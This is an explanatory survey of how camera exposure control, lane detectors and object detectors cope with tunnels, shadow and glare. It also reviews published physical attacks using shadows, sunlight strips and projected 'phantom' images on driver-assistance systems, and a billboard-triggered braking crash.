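A tunnel is visible before the car reaches it, so a program could change the exposure early. Tomasi, Wagstaff and colleagues (2021), another University of Toronto group, trained a neural network to do this in *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection*. They wanted to improve visual odometry, which estimates a vehicle's motion by matching distinctive points between successive images. Over-exposed images contain few such points.

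The network takes the last three images, together with the gain and exposure time of each, and outputs the settings for the next one. To train it, the researchers mounted two identical cameras side by side on a car. One used reference settings, and the other varied them randomly by up to 50%. For each moment, a program searched the next four time steps for the image with the most distinctive points and for the pair of images with the most matching points. The network learned to predict the average of the settings used for these two results. Because the target came from later images, using signs of an approaching tunnel could improve the network's predictions.

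The training data consisted of 58,782 images from 55 drives. The researchers collected most of them with the camera's built-in control as the reference, then trained the network and used it as the reference for the rest. They tested the result on 18 tunnel traverses. Sixteen came from eight drives around a route in London, Ontario, with two tunnel passages of about 80 metres each, and two came from drives through a motorway exit tunnel in Toronto.

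They compared the network with the built-in control and with a method by Shin and colleagues that searches for good settings by taking trial images. The table gives the number of matches between successive images in the tunnel sections, using a standard matching program called ORB:

| Test | Median, other method | Median, network | Minimum, other method | Minimum, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, built-in control | 393 | 395 | 54 | 98 |
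| London, Shin's method | 131 | 202 | 0 | 37 |
| Toronto, built-in control | 323 | 357 | 63 | 96 |

In London, the network had almost the same median as the built-in exposure control but nearly twice the minimum. The minimum matters more here because odometry can fail after a few bad images. With a second matching program, libviso2, the median rose from 5,350 to 7,380.

Tomasi and colleagues also processed the images with a transformation meant to reduce the effect of illumination. It lowered the London minimum from 54 to 10 with the built-in control and from 98 to 40 with the network. Like illumination-invariant imaging, the transformation cannot restore detail lost to saturation.

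The clearest result came from ORB-SLAM2, a program that tracks a camera's position while mapping its surroundings. It lost track in all eight drives of the comparison, six in London and two in Toronto, with the built-in control, but in none of them with the network. Every failure came from over-exposed images at a tunnel exit, as expected from the slow recovery from saturation.

This is strong evidence that early adjustment helps odometry, but only the two Toronto drives went through a tunnel that was not in the training data. The cameras took about 15 images per second, so a control loop that makes one correction per image would recover half as fast as it would at 30. The training also rewarded matchable points anywhere in the image. A textured wall has many more of these than a plain dark van, so the best settings for odometry may not be the best for detecting the van.

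### How much the light changes

Tomasi and colleagues write that brightness may change by up to 120 dB at a tunnel, a figure they took from a 2015 paper by Westerhoff, Meuter and Kummert. Gamache and colleagues also quote 120 dB from an earlier paper, for the scene at a tunnel exit, but the light levels they give, 30 and 80,000 lux, differ by only 69 dB.

With the same range of surfaces as in the earlier tunnel example, differences in reflectance add 24 dB, for a total of 93 dB. Lamps and reflections of the sun could supply the remaining 27 dB needed to reach 120 dB, so that figure is plausible as the range within one scene. It is too high for the change in general lighting at this tunnel. With 80,000 lux outside, a change of 120 dB would require 0.08 lux inside, about as dark as a moonlit road.

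### An abrupt change in simulation

Yan and colleagues tested a more sudden change in CARLA, a driving simulator. To imitate tunnels, they switched the whole scene between day and night without warning. When the scene went from dark to bright, the average-based rule often produced saturated images. A learned controller, adapted from the one by Onzon, Mannan and Heide, avoided this by using moderate settings, and the detector found more objects. When the scene went from bright to dark, all the methods performed about as well as they did in constant darkness, so learned control helped little.

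The evidence for this is example images, with no separate scores for the transitions. In the standard simulated test, the overall detection scores were 0.325 for the full JOCA system and 0.303 for a system with the average-based rule, but these scores cover all kinds of lighting, and the two systems also had different camera hardware. The controller also had no way to anticipate the switch. A real tunnel exit is visible in advance, so a controller like Tomasi and colleagues' could handle it better than one that only keeps to moderate settings.

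### Recording several exposures

Even a perfectly timed exposure cannot suit both sides of a tunnel mouth if the scene exceeds the camera's dynamic range. An 8-bit image has a range of about 48 dB, far less than the 93 dB estimated above. A high-dynamic-range sensor that reaches 120 dB could record both the tunnel wall and a traffic light outside, but the image processor would still have to preserve the traffic light's colour when compressing the image to 8 bits.

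If such a sensor combines a long and a short exposure that start at different times, moving objects appear in two places. A pedestrian crossing 10 metres ahead at 1.5 m/s moves 7 pixels in a thirtieth of a second, enough to leave a faint double image, or ghost, along the edges. Software can align the exposures before merging them, but Gamache and colleagues note that this works badly where the reference image is saturated. At a tunnel exit, most of the view may be saturated.

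Gamache and colleagues cycle their camera through a dark, a medium and a bright exposure. Instead of merging the images, their program matches points directly between those with similar settings. One control loop sets the dark exposure so that only about 1% of pixels are nearly saturated, and another sets the bright exposure so that only about 1% are nearly black. The camera therefore already has a usable exposure when the light changes.

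The tests used a one-fifth-scale remote-controlled car in a tunnel about 21 metres long. The car drove at 4.3 m/s, but the camera took only four images per second, so the scene shifted as much between images as it would at 32 m/s with 30 images per second. Compared with ordinary auto-exposure images, the combined method cut the error in the estimated position and orientation by 78%. However, the lower speed did not reproduce the motion blur of a fast car, and the matching program does not yet run in real time. The tunnel entrance was also too gradual to disrupt any of the exposure methods.

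Cycling through exposures also makes each one less frequent. In the sequence dark, medium, bright, medium, a camera taking 30 images per second takes a dark one every 0.13 seconds, or every 3.7 metres at 100 km/h. If only the dark exposure preserves the colour of a traffic light, the detector can check that colour only this often. In the 2019 simulations of car detection, taking several exposures was no better on average than taking a well-chosen single one, but those scenes had a brightness range of about 500 to 1, much less than at a tunnel mouth.

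Other designs need only one exposure period. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) proposes a separate exposure time for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, to suit both bright and dark parts of the scene. In a modulo sensor, a pixel that reaches its maximum value starts again from zero, and software works out how often this happened. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* reports that a detector performed about as well on images recovered this way as on conventional high-dynamic-range images, and much better than on saturated ones.

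### LED lamps that seem to go out

Short exposures also cause problems with LED traffic lights, brake lights and tunnel lamps. Many LEDs switch on and off too quickly for people to notice. Suppose a lamp pulses 100 times per second and is lit for 2 milliseconds of every 10. A 1-millisecond exposure misses the light if it falls entirely within the 8 dark milliseconds, which happens in 70% of images. The lamp then seems to flicker or go out, and a detector may fail to recognise a working traffic light.

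An exposure of 10 milliseconds always collects the light of one full pulse, but in bright sun an ordinary pixel would saturate long before the exposure ended. Sensors with flicker mitigation allow longer exposures by using pixels that can hold more charge or are less sensitive. A second, short exposure can bring the flicker back. If the first exposure of the sensor by Oh, Velichko, Johnson and colleagues lasts 10 milliseconds, the second lasts only 0.08 milliseconds and would miss this lamp in about 79% of images.

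Pulsed lamps may light the entire road in a tunnel. A sensor that reads its image line by line can then record light and dark bands across the image. The average brightness may also vary from one image to the next, and an auto-exposure program could respond to the pulses as if the lighting had changed.

### Lighting and warnings for human drivers

Tunnel designers have long dealt with a similar delay in the human eye. *Why is tunnel lighting important?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, explains that the eye needs several seconds to adjust and recommends changing the light gradually at both the entrance and the exit. In practice, the lamps near the entrance are brighter by day than those further in.

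This also helps cameras. If the light falls to a hundredth over 5 seconds, each image at 30 per second is only about 3% darker than the last, which even a slow control loop can follow. But lamps cannot match full sunlight, so a large, sudden change in brightness remains at the tunnel mouth, and a short underpass has no room for a gradual change. The eye adapts to brightness faster than to darkness, so the entrance is usually harder for a driver, whereas the exit was harder for the cameras in Tomasi and colleagues' tests. In the master's thesis *Autonomous Vehicles in Road Tunnels*, Malik (2023) found very little research on how automated vehicles handle tunnels.

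For now, carmakers rely on the driver to handle the problem. Kia warns that its emergency braking may operate abnormally in tunnels, and *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control* gives the same warning for cruise control. Sanjay (2021), in *Your ACC can't work well in tunnels*, reports that the manual of the Perodua Ativa, a small Malaysian car, warns against using adaptive cruise control in tunnels at all. He explains that the camera needs time to adjust.

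A copy of Subaru's 2022 manual on manuals.online lists tunnel entrances and exits as difficult conditions for its pair of forward cameras. In an earlier manual, Subaru compares these cameras to human eyes and says that whatever makes it hard for the driver to see ahead also affects the cameras. That comparison could mislead a driver into switching cruise control off at the dark entrance and on again once inside. Cruise control would then be running at the exit, where the built-in exposure control failed in every one of Tomasi and colleagues' comparison drives.

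## How much shadow, glare and tunnel portals cost lane and object detectors

CULane is a collection of road images for testing lane detectors, the programs that find the painted lines a car steers by. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017, *Spatial As Deep*) built it by mounting cameras on six vehicles in Beijing, recording more than 55 hours of video and extracting 133,235 images. They sorted the 34,680 test images into normal scenes and eight difficult categories, including shadow and dazzling light. Comparing a detector's results across these categories shows roughly how much worse it performs in bad light.

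The researchers drew as many as four lane lines in each image as smooth curves. They included lines that were hidden by vehicles or worn away, judging their position from the surroundings. A detector therefore gets credit for predicting lines that are not visible in the image.

### How a detected line is scored

To score a detected line, a program draws both it and the labelled line as bands 30 pixels wide. It then divides the area that both bands cover by the total area they cover together. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), and the usual test requires it to exceed 0.5. If the two lines run parallel, d pixels apart, then

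IoU = (30 − d) / (30 + d)

so the detected line can be almost 10 pixels off. A stricter test, at 0.75, allows only about 4 pixels.

The F1 score combines precision, here the share of detected lines that are correct, with recall, the share of labelled lines that the detector found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of shaded images contains 40 labelled lines. A detector reports 35 lines, of which 28 are correct. Its precision is 28/35, or 80%, its recall is 28/40, or 70%, and its F1 score is about 75%. Each of the seven false lines lowers F1 as much as each of the twelve missed ones, so the score does not show which kind of error was more common. A line drawn 15 pixels from its label counts as both a false line and a missed one, because the two do not match.

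Because of perspective, IoU also depends mostly on the road just ahead of the car. The camera in the earlier examples is 1.4 m above the road and has a focal length of 1,400 pixels. In its image, a straight line visible from 8 to 100 m ahead covers about 225 rows, and the part between 8 and 20 m takes up 147 of them. If an overpass's shadow hides everything beyond 20 m and the detector's line stops there, the IoU is still 0.65 and the line counts as correct, even though a car travelling at 25 m/s reaches the shadow in 0.8 seconds.

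### The gap between normal scenes and bad light

Pan and colleagues compared a plain neural network with Spatial CNN, their own design, which passes information along the lane. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020) and *Dense Hybrid Proposal Modulation for Lane Detection* (2023) list scores for later detectors, and the table below includes one from each. All values are F1 scores in per cent, at an IoU of 0.5:

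| Detector | Normal | Shadow | Dazzling light | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network (2017) | 83.1 | 54.7 | 49.9 | 63.2 |
| Spatial CNN (2017) | 90.6 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 71.6 |
| ERFNet-E2E (listed in 2020) | 91.0 | 74.1 | 64.5 | 74.0 |
| CondLaneNet, small version (listed in 2023) | 92.9 | 80.0 | 70.7 | 78.1 |

From Spatial CNN to CondLaneNet, the gap between scores in normal scenes and in shadow fell from 23.7 points to 12.9, and the gap for dazzling light fell from 32.1 to 22.2. Progress has since slowed. The best version of *DiffusionLane* (2025) scored 81.3 on all images, about three points more than CondLaneNet, so the shadow gap has probably narrowed only a little. In dazzling light, *DiffusionLane* scored 74.8, still 18 points below CondLaneNet's score in normal scenes.

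Recent gains can be very small. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026) raised the overall score of an existing detector from 78.95 to 79.09. The improved detector scored only 60.86 under the stricter test, which means many of the lines counted as correct in the overall score are only roughly in the right place.

### Filling in a hidden line, or inventing one

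A plain network works out each part of its result mainly from the image around that part, which may show nothing but shadow. Spatial CNN adds a step that carries evidence along the lane. It first reduces the image to a grid of 36 rows and 100 columns, then updates the grid one row at a time:

new row = old row + f(filter applied to the previous new row)

The filter, which the network learns in training, combines values from nine neighbouring points in the previous row, and f replaces negative results with zero. The network does this row by row up and down the image, and column by column left and right.

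Suppose the filter adds half of each row's updated evidence for a line to the next row. In four successive rows, the evidence for a real line is 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, because tree shadow covers it in the middle two. Spots of sunlight elsewhere in those two rows have a value of 0.3, so judging each row separately would give the wrong position in both. After the update, the real line has values of 0.9, 0.55, 0.375 and 1.09, so it is stronger than the spots in both shaded rows. The spots stay at 0.3 because they are in different places in each row.

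This works only because each row also passes on the evidence it received from earlier rows. If each row passed on just its original value, the line's value in the third row would be only 0.15, lower than the sunlight's. On CULane, a version of Spatial CNN that passed on only the original values scored 65.2, compared with 71.6 for the full version.

The same step can strengthen a false line. Sunlight shining between the bars of a railing can make a straight, bright stripe on the road. If the stripe also starts at 0.3 in the two shaded rows, its value rises to 0.45 in the second, while the hidden line has only 0.375, so the detector would follow the stripe. Spatial CNN's final step adds to the risk. Once a small extra network gives a line more than a 50% chance of existing, the program takes the strongest point in every twentieth row and joins these points with a smooth curve, even if some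 of them are weak.

Other detectors have built-in assumptions about a lane's shape. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one type that adjusts ready-made reference lines and another that calculates the coefficients of a curve. Both can draw a continuous line through a patch of shade. But if the shade distorts the calculation, the error can shift the whole line, including the well-lit part.

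CULane's labels contain no lane lines at crossroads, so every line detected there is a false alarm. Spatial CNN produced 1,990 false alarms, slightly fewer than the plain network's 2,060, and CondLaneNet produced 1,364. BézierLaneNet, which fits curves, produced only 888, but it scored about three points lower than CondLaneNet in shadow, so detecting fewer false lines may have come with missing some real ones.

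Pan and colleagues also tried their method on Cityscapes, a set of street images where the task is to label every pixel. The camera car's bonnet was visible at the bottom of the images, but the network had been given no label for it in training. The network gave the bonnet a jumble of labels without the message-passing step, but labelled it as road with the step, because evidence for road had spread from the surrounding pixels.

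### Shadows that look like lane lines

CULane cannot isolate the effect of shadow because its shaded images show different streets from its normal ones. A street shaded by trees may also have more parked cars or more worn paint. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with LanEvil++, a set of 94 scenes in the CARLA simulator that show the same place with and without a misleading feature. Some scenes contain shadows cast by streetlights, fences, railings or overhead wires, and others contain reflections, damaged road surfaces or traffic that hides the lines.

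Seven lane detectors were trained on 40,000 simulated images without these features, then tested on about 50,000 others. Shadow lowered their F1 scores by 9.5 to 15.8 points, and by 12.8 on average. GANet lost the most, falling from 89.3 to 73.5. LaneFormer, which had the best score without shadow, fell from 90.2 to 76.4.

Zhang and colleagues call shadow the most disruptive of their four categories because it reduced accuracy the most, by an average of 7.2 points, compared with 6.9 for reflections. Accuracy here is the share of points along a line that the detector places within 20 pixels of the label. Measured by F1 score, reflections did more harm than shadow, with an average loss of 13.4 points.

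The simulator also affects the results. The detector LaneATT, trained on CULane, scored 76.7 on CULane's own test images but 56.0 on LanEvil++. After further training on clean simulated images, it reached 68.4. Since these images contained none of the misleading features, much of the original drop probably came from the simulator's look. LanEvil++ is therefore better for comparing scenes with and without shadow than for predicting how often a detector will fail on a real road.

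Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy. They located the areas of difficult images where a detector's attention did not match the labelled lines, then cut out these areas and pasted them into training images. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points, while older ways of altering training images raised it by less than 1.5.

### Ten tunnels in China

Researchers in Chongqing studied tunnel portals in *Perceptual Elements and Sensitivity Analysis of Urban Tunnel Portals for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Experts scored the parts of the scene by function and safety, and the researchers selected nine as critical, including the road surface, lane markings, vehicles and the portal. They defined 48 types of scene by combining required and optional elements. They collected 376 usable images and trained a network to label every pixel, then ran field tests at ten urban tunnels.

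The study uses the time the network takes to process each element as a measure of how sensitive the system is to it. Road surfaces, lane markings, cars and motorcycles took less than 6.5 milliseconds. Portal structures and the vegetation around them took more than 7.5, which made them the hardest to recognise on this measure. The researchers found the ranking statistically stable in clear daytime conditions.

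Processing time is a weak measure of difficulty, however. A network of this type does nearly the same arithmetic for any image of a given size, so it can mislabel a portal as quickly as it labels one correctly. The differences are too small to matter for braking, since a car at 60 km/h travels less than 2 centimetres in a millisecond. The researchers also kept only images with a brightness between 30 and 220, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This would remove nearly black and nearly white images, in which a tunnel mouth is most likely to hide a vehicle.

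### Six object detectors with a failing camera

Ceccarelli and Secci at the University of Florence tested six car detectors on images altered to imitate camera failures, some of which made the images very dark or very bright. They took the images from KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded around Karlsruhe, and altered them using 130 different settings. They tested the four detectors that use one camera on 480 images. For the two that use a pair of cameras, they used 500 image pairs and altered only one camera's image in each pair.

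The score was average precision, which averages a detector's precision over 40 levels of recall. A detected car counted only if its box overlapped the labelled one by at least 70%. The failures most relevant to difficult light had these effects:

| Simulated failure | Effect on detection |
|---|---|
| Brightness, ten settings | Drastic losses at large changes, including for the detectors with two cameras |
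| Flare, one camera | Large losses, from 87% to 60% for FastBox and from 89% to 57% for SqueezeDet+ |
| Flare, two cameras | Losses of at most 13 points |
| Blur, at one strong setting | No detector above 60%, although people could still make out the vehicles |

A second camera helped against flare, which often covered only a small part of one image. It did not help against a large change in brightness, because these detectors need two good images to compare. At a tunnel mouth, the change would affect both cameras at the same time, so a pair could do worse than in this test.

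FastBox, which was trained with random changes of brightness and contrast, handled altered brightness slightly better than the other three single-camera detectors. The training may explain this, but FastBox also has a different design, and Ceccarelli and Secci do not consider the evidence sufficient.

### Artificial and real exposure errors

A daylight image darkened by software has less noise than one taken in the dark. A pixel that catches 3,600 photons in daylight varies by about 60, or 1.7%, and making the image a hundred times darker leaves the variation at 1.7% before rounding. A pixel that really catches only 36 photons varies by about 6, or 17%. Rounding the darkened image to 256 levels also destroys some of its faint detail. Software darkens the whole image, whereas a camera approaching a tunnel records a dark opening in a bright scene.

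Artificial brightening can be too mild to reproduce real overexposure. One of Ceccarelli and Secci's settings multiplies brightness by 1.5, which saturates only pixels that were above 170 out of 255. At a tunnel exit, the exposure can be more than a thousand times too high until auto-exposure adjusts.

Generative networks can produce more convincing changes of light. *HG-Lane* (2026) started from 5,000 normal CULane images and generated 5,000 images each for night, dusk, snow, rain and fog, so nobody had to label the lanes again. But the training and test images for these five conditions come from the same generator. A high score may therefore show that a detector has adapted to the generator's version of dusk, and ruling this out would require a test on real dusk images.

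*Worsening Perception* (Fursa, Fandi and colleagues, 2021) argues that simulated bad conditions need not look realistic, as long as they reduce a detector's performance by the same amount as real ones. The study simulated water drops on the lens and fading light for an autonomous racing car that detects traffic cones. This standard is useful for simulated tunnels too, but checking it would require recordings from real tunnel entrances and exits.

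For *Edge-Assisted Object Perception for Autonomous Vehicles under Challenging Exposure and Blur Conditions*, Wang, Yao and Shi drove a car with cameras along motorways, local streets and residential roads in 2024 and collected 10,000 images. They chose 800 with moderate to severe exposure problems or blur and labelled the cars and trucks by hand. They trained a detector called YOLO-EXB on 640 of these images and tested it on the other 160. YOLO-EXB extends YOLO, a family of fast object detectors, with a component that relates distant parts of the image to one another. They report that it detected vehicles better than two standard versions of YOLO, YOLOv8 and YOLO11.

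The test set has only 160 images and mixes exposure problems with blur, so the result is weak evidence about any one kind of light. The images also cannot show how a detector recovers at a tunnel exit, because the cameras took one image per second and the exposure may settle in less than half a second.

Other test sets contain even fewer images with shadow or glare. *CeyMo* (2021), a benchmark for arrows and other markings on the road surface, has 788 test images, of which 74 are in shadow and 56 in dazzling light. If a detector gets 80% of 74 independent images right, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a lead of a few points over another detector is weak evidence that it is better.

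CULane is much larger, but it has no category for tunnels, and its images come from continuous video. *GFSR* (2026) removed near-identical images from CULane's training set to keep its detector from overfitting to them. If the test set has similar repetition, its categories contain fewer distinct scenes than images.

### From single images to braking

A score averaged over separate images does not show how long each failure lasts. Suppose two detectors each miss a stopped car in 60 of 300 images taken over 10 seconds, giving both a recall of 80%. One misses it in every fifth image, and a tracker can easily fill these gaps of a thirtieth of a second. The other misses it for two seconds in a row under an overpass, during which the car carrying the detector travels 50 metres towards it at 25 m/s.

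Distance matters as well. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, judge detection by whether it comes early enough to stop. For a speed of s km/h, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f, they calculate the stopping distance in metres as

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Detecting a stop sign at 40 m is early enough on the dry road but too late on the wet one, though an ordinary benchmark scores both the same. Vassilev and colleagues ran five detectors, mostly on simulated scenes, and required their average confidence in the sign to be high enough before the car reached the stopping distance. Fog and low sun reduced performance the most. However,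 the average can hide the failure of a single detector, which matters if a car uses only that one.

Results from driving tests can differ greatly from scores on images. Ceccarelli and Secci also had a camera-only program drive a simulated car while they altered every image. Even when the images were completely black, the car sometimes reached its destination on a straight road, because it kept going and nothing was in the way. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with LaneATT. Its F1 fell by an average of about 11 points across all the misleading features in LanEvil++, but when it steered a small robot around a model road, the robot completed 32 of 40 runs without misleading features and only 9 of 40 with shadows or surface damage.

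False alarms are even harder to measure with a set of images, because a rate that is unacceptable on the road can be too low to show up in the test. If a braking system made 34,680 independent decisions, as many as CULane has test images, without a false alarm, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 11,600 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system making one decision per second would brake for no reason about once every three hours.

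## Cast shadows and projected images that detectors take for real objects

Benchmarks such as CULane measure how well detectors perform in whatever light the cameras recorded. Security researchers search for a particular shadow or image that makes a detector fail. Because they choose these shadows and images to cause failures, their success rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving. But the tests change one thing and leave the rest of the scene alone, so they give good evidence of what a detector responds to.

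### A shadow on a speed-limit sign

*Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes using shadows to mislead two neural networks that classify pictures of traffic signs. One was trained on 16 types of US sign from the LISA dataset, and the other on 43 types of German sign from the GTSRB dataset. Without added shadows, both classified at least 99% of the test images correctly.

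The researchers based the darkness of their simulated shadows on 400 photographs, in which the lightness of shaded areas averaged 43% of the lightness outside them. This lightness scale follows human vision, so for a white surface 43% means only about 13% of the light, close to the tenth assumed for the overpass. A search program then tried triangular shadows on each sign until the network misclassified it, using the network's scores but not its inner workings.

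The search succeeded for 98.23% of the LISA images, after an average of 91 tries, and for 90.47% of the GTSRB images, after an average of 127. With fainter shadows, at 70% of the surrounding lightness, it succeeded for 73% of the LISA images and 67% of the GTSRB images. These figures mean that a harmful shadow exists for nearly every sign, but they don't show that most shadows are harmful.

For an outdoor test, the researchers shaded part of a real 25 mph sign with cardboard and filmed it while moving the camera closer. The network misclassified all 220 frames, 95.91% of them as 35 mph, so a program that takes a majority vote over successive frames would also have settled on 35. But the test used only one sign, and the researchers marked its position in each frame by hand. A complete system would first have to find the sign, and the test did not show how the shadow would affect that step.

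The network may mistake the shadow's edge for part of a digit, although the experiments don't identify the feature responsible. The shadow's position matters. In a simulation with eight German signs, the shadow moved with the sun, and each error lasted between tens of seconds and several minutes. The network classified one 30 km/h sign as 80 for two minutes, then as 20 for 45 seconds, then correctly again. A branch or a lamppost could in principle cause a similar error for a few minutes a day, and an investigator who tested the sign an hour later would not see it.

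Zhong and colleagues also retrained both networks on images with random shadows:

| Network | Correct on clean images, before and after | Attack success, before and after | Average tries, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 99.6% and 99.6% | 98% and 59% | 91 and 850 |
| GTSRB | 99.0% and 98.9% | 90% and 74% | 127 and 465 |

The retraining barely reduced accuracy and made harmful shadows harder to find, but the search still found one for most signs. Random shadows are more like those on ordinary roads than those an attacker would choose, so this training may help more in ordinary driving than the table shows, but the researchers did not measure that.

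Other groups have since adopted the test. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) extended it to Street View photographs of real signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes it as one of three attacks and applies it to transformers, newer networks that relate distant parts of an image to one another.

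### Sunlight in the shape of a lane line

Lane detectors can fail on the opposite pattern, a narrow strip of sunlight inside a shadow. As in the overpass example, a strip of sunlit bare asphalt can be twice as bright as the real lane line in the shade beside it.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested sunlit strips in shaded areas on three lane detectors, CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. All three marked the strips as lane lines when their width and direction were similar to those of real ones. The paper attributes this to shadow removal, which can brighten the shaded area but leave the strip in place as if it were paint. However, the experiments do not isolate shadow removal as the cause.

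The researchers also tested the strips in the CARLA simulator on openpilot, an open-source program that detects lane lines, steers and controls speed. With a single strip, the car soon went back to following the kerb or the real line, but two parallel strips, which together looked like a complete lane, made it leave its own lane. The longest strips caused this in 93% of runs on average.

A brighter strip also misled openpilot sooner. On a model road 165 cm long, a strip lit at 757 lux misled it after 10 cm, while one lit at 40 lux did so after 64 cm.

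The researchers then fitted a Honda Civic with an openpilot device and drove it on a closed site, where real sunlight formed the strips. The car followed the strips into cardboard barriers. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the painted lane was only 1.6 metres wide, narrower than the car, so the steering program was already in an unusual situation before the strips appeared.

Blurring the images or adding noise gave almost no protection. Extreme JPEG compression removed 39–45% of the false lines, but it damaged the image enough that it would probably harm normal lane keeping. A tracker that predicts each line's position from earlier frames worked better, keeping the system from accepting 58.5–68% of the false lines. The rest got through. A strip of sunlight stays in place on the road, so it can look as steady from frame to frame as paint.

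A driver may not notice the strips in time to intervene. In simulated videos of a clear day, participants failed to report them in 80% of trials. In similar videos without strips, participants reported nothing unusual in 86% of trials, so the strips raised the rate of reports by only a few points.

### Projected people and signs

A projector adds light where a shadow removes it, but in a camera image either can look like a marking on a surface. Suppose a sign has white areas with a reflectance of 0.6 and dark digits with a reflectance of 0.1, under an even 100 lux. These areas reflect 60 and 10 units of light. A plain wall with a reflectance of 0.4 reflects the same amounts if a projector puts 150 lux on some parts and 25 on others. The brightness values in the image alone are not enough to tell whether the pattern is paint or light.

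In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, mostly from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, tested how commercial driver-assistance systems respond to "phantoms". They use the term for any picture without depth, projected or shown on a screen, that a system treats as a real object.

One of the systems was the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that warns the driver but does not control the car. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes how the researchers installed it in a Renault Captur and drove along a university street with a 30 km/h limit. When a drone projected a 90 km/h sign onto a building, the unit reported a limit of 90 km/h to the driver.

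The unit seems to have relied heavily on shape, since it ignored projected signs of the wrong shape but accepted ones of the wrong colour or size. Its tolerance for size is easier to understand, because a small sign nearby can look the same in a single image as a large one further away. The projections worked best in the late afternoon and at night, because daylight weakens their contrast. If daylight adds 1,000 lux to the wall in the example, the ratio between its bright and dark parts falls from 6:1 to about 1.1:1.

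The other system was a Tesla Model X, which had radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. On a closed road, the researchers set its cruise control to 18 mph and projected a human figure onto the asphalt ahead. The car displayed a pedestrian and braked to 14 mph. In another test, it followed projected lane lines towards the oncoming lane until the driver took over.

Nassi and colleagues also showed the Tesla a stop sign for half a second within an advertisement on a screen, and the car stopped in the road. According to Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*, an image had to appear for 0.42 seconds to mislead the Tesla reliably, but only an eighth of a second to mislead the Mobileye unit. Requiring an object to persist for several frames therefore offers limited protection. Requiring it to persist much longer would filter out these brief images but also delay braking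 for real people.

The figure on the asphalt had no height, so the radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing solid to detect. Nassi and colleagues think the car braked because Tesla preferred to be "better safe than sorry" when only the camera detected an obstacle. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the car's behaviour, without having Tesla's rules for combining sensors. Radar and ultrasonic sensors could help little with lane lines and signs anyway, because they cannot read a number or reliably detect paint.

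### What the makers replied

Mobileye told the researchers that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw, and nothing of interest", according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*. The company thought the unit had correctly accepted an image of a street sign. Its executives told Ars Technica that this level of image recognition would also be good enough for partly automated cars, because other data, such as GPS, would limit the effect of a false sign.

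Checking signs against a map is a reasonable answer to a 90 km/h sign in a 30 km/h street, since a map can contain the usual limit. It could also help catch the error when Zhong and colleagues' network classified a shaded sign as 35 mph. But it doesn't help with pedestrians, who aren't on any map, and the map can be wrong about a temporary limit at roadworks.

Tesla declined to comment on the behaviour of a car whose internal configuration the researchers had changed. The researchers had switched on an experimental function for recognising stop signs, but they told Threatpost that they had not altered the functions that made the car brake for the figure or follow the projected lines. Tesla's objection therefore applies only to the stop-sign test.

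Cyber@BGU's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a reprint of an Ars Technica article, concludes that the Tesla mostly reacted sensibly to deliberate attempts to confuse it. Slowing by 4 mph for something that looks like a person is a minor drawback if the person might be real. The article also notes that the driver in the lane test followed Tesla's instructions, but it cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on.

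### Vans on a billboard

In May 2024, a similar error contributed to a crash without any attacker. A Li Auto L9, a large Chinese SUV, braked sharply on the G70 Expressway in Hubei province, and the car behind ran into it. According to CarExpert's *active safety system mistakes billboard for reality and this is the result*, the system mistook two vans pictured on a billboard above the road for real ones. The article reports no injuries. The driver said that emergency braking had brought the car from 77 km/h to a halt, according to Carscoops.

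The manufacturer confirmed the cause, so it is better established here than in most such cases. *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says* (Wu, 2024) reports that the company found the system had mistaken a truck pictured on a roadside billboard for a parked one. The accounts differ on the type of vehicle and the position of the billboard, but in all of them a picture triggered the braking. Wu also mentions a Li Auto L7 that braked in 2023 for a runner pictured on a billboard.

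A picture of a vehicle on a billboard can closely imitate a stopped vehicle, even as a car approaches it. If a printed van is twice life-size, it looks as large from 120 metres as a real van does from 60. A system that judges distance by size would estimate both the distance and the car's approach speed at half their true values. Dividing distance by speed would still give the correct time until the car reaches the billboard. The printed van therefore grows in the camera image as a real van would, but it also moves upwards and out of view as the car gets close. A system could use that movement to recognise that the van is above the road.

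It is unclear whether the car had lidar. CarExpert attributes the detection to lidar, and Carscoops lists lidar among the L9's sensors. But Wu identifies the car as an L9 Pro, and in Pandaily's *Li Auto Responds to the Vehicle Detects Pedestrians in Unmanned Cemetery*, Li Auto describes combining lidar and cameras as a feature of its Max models. If the car did have lidar, the sensor should have measured a flat board, and the software failed to use that measurement to cancel the braking.

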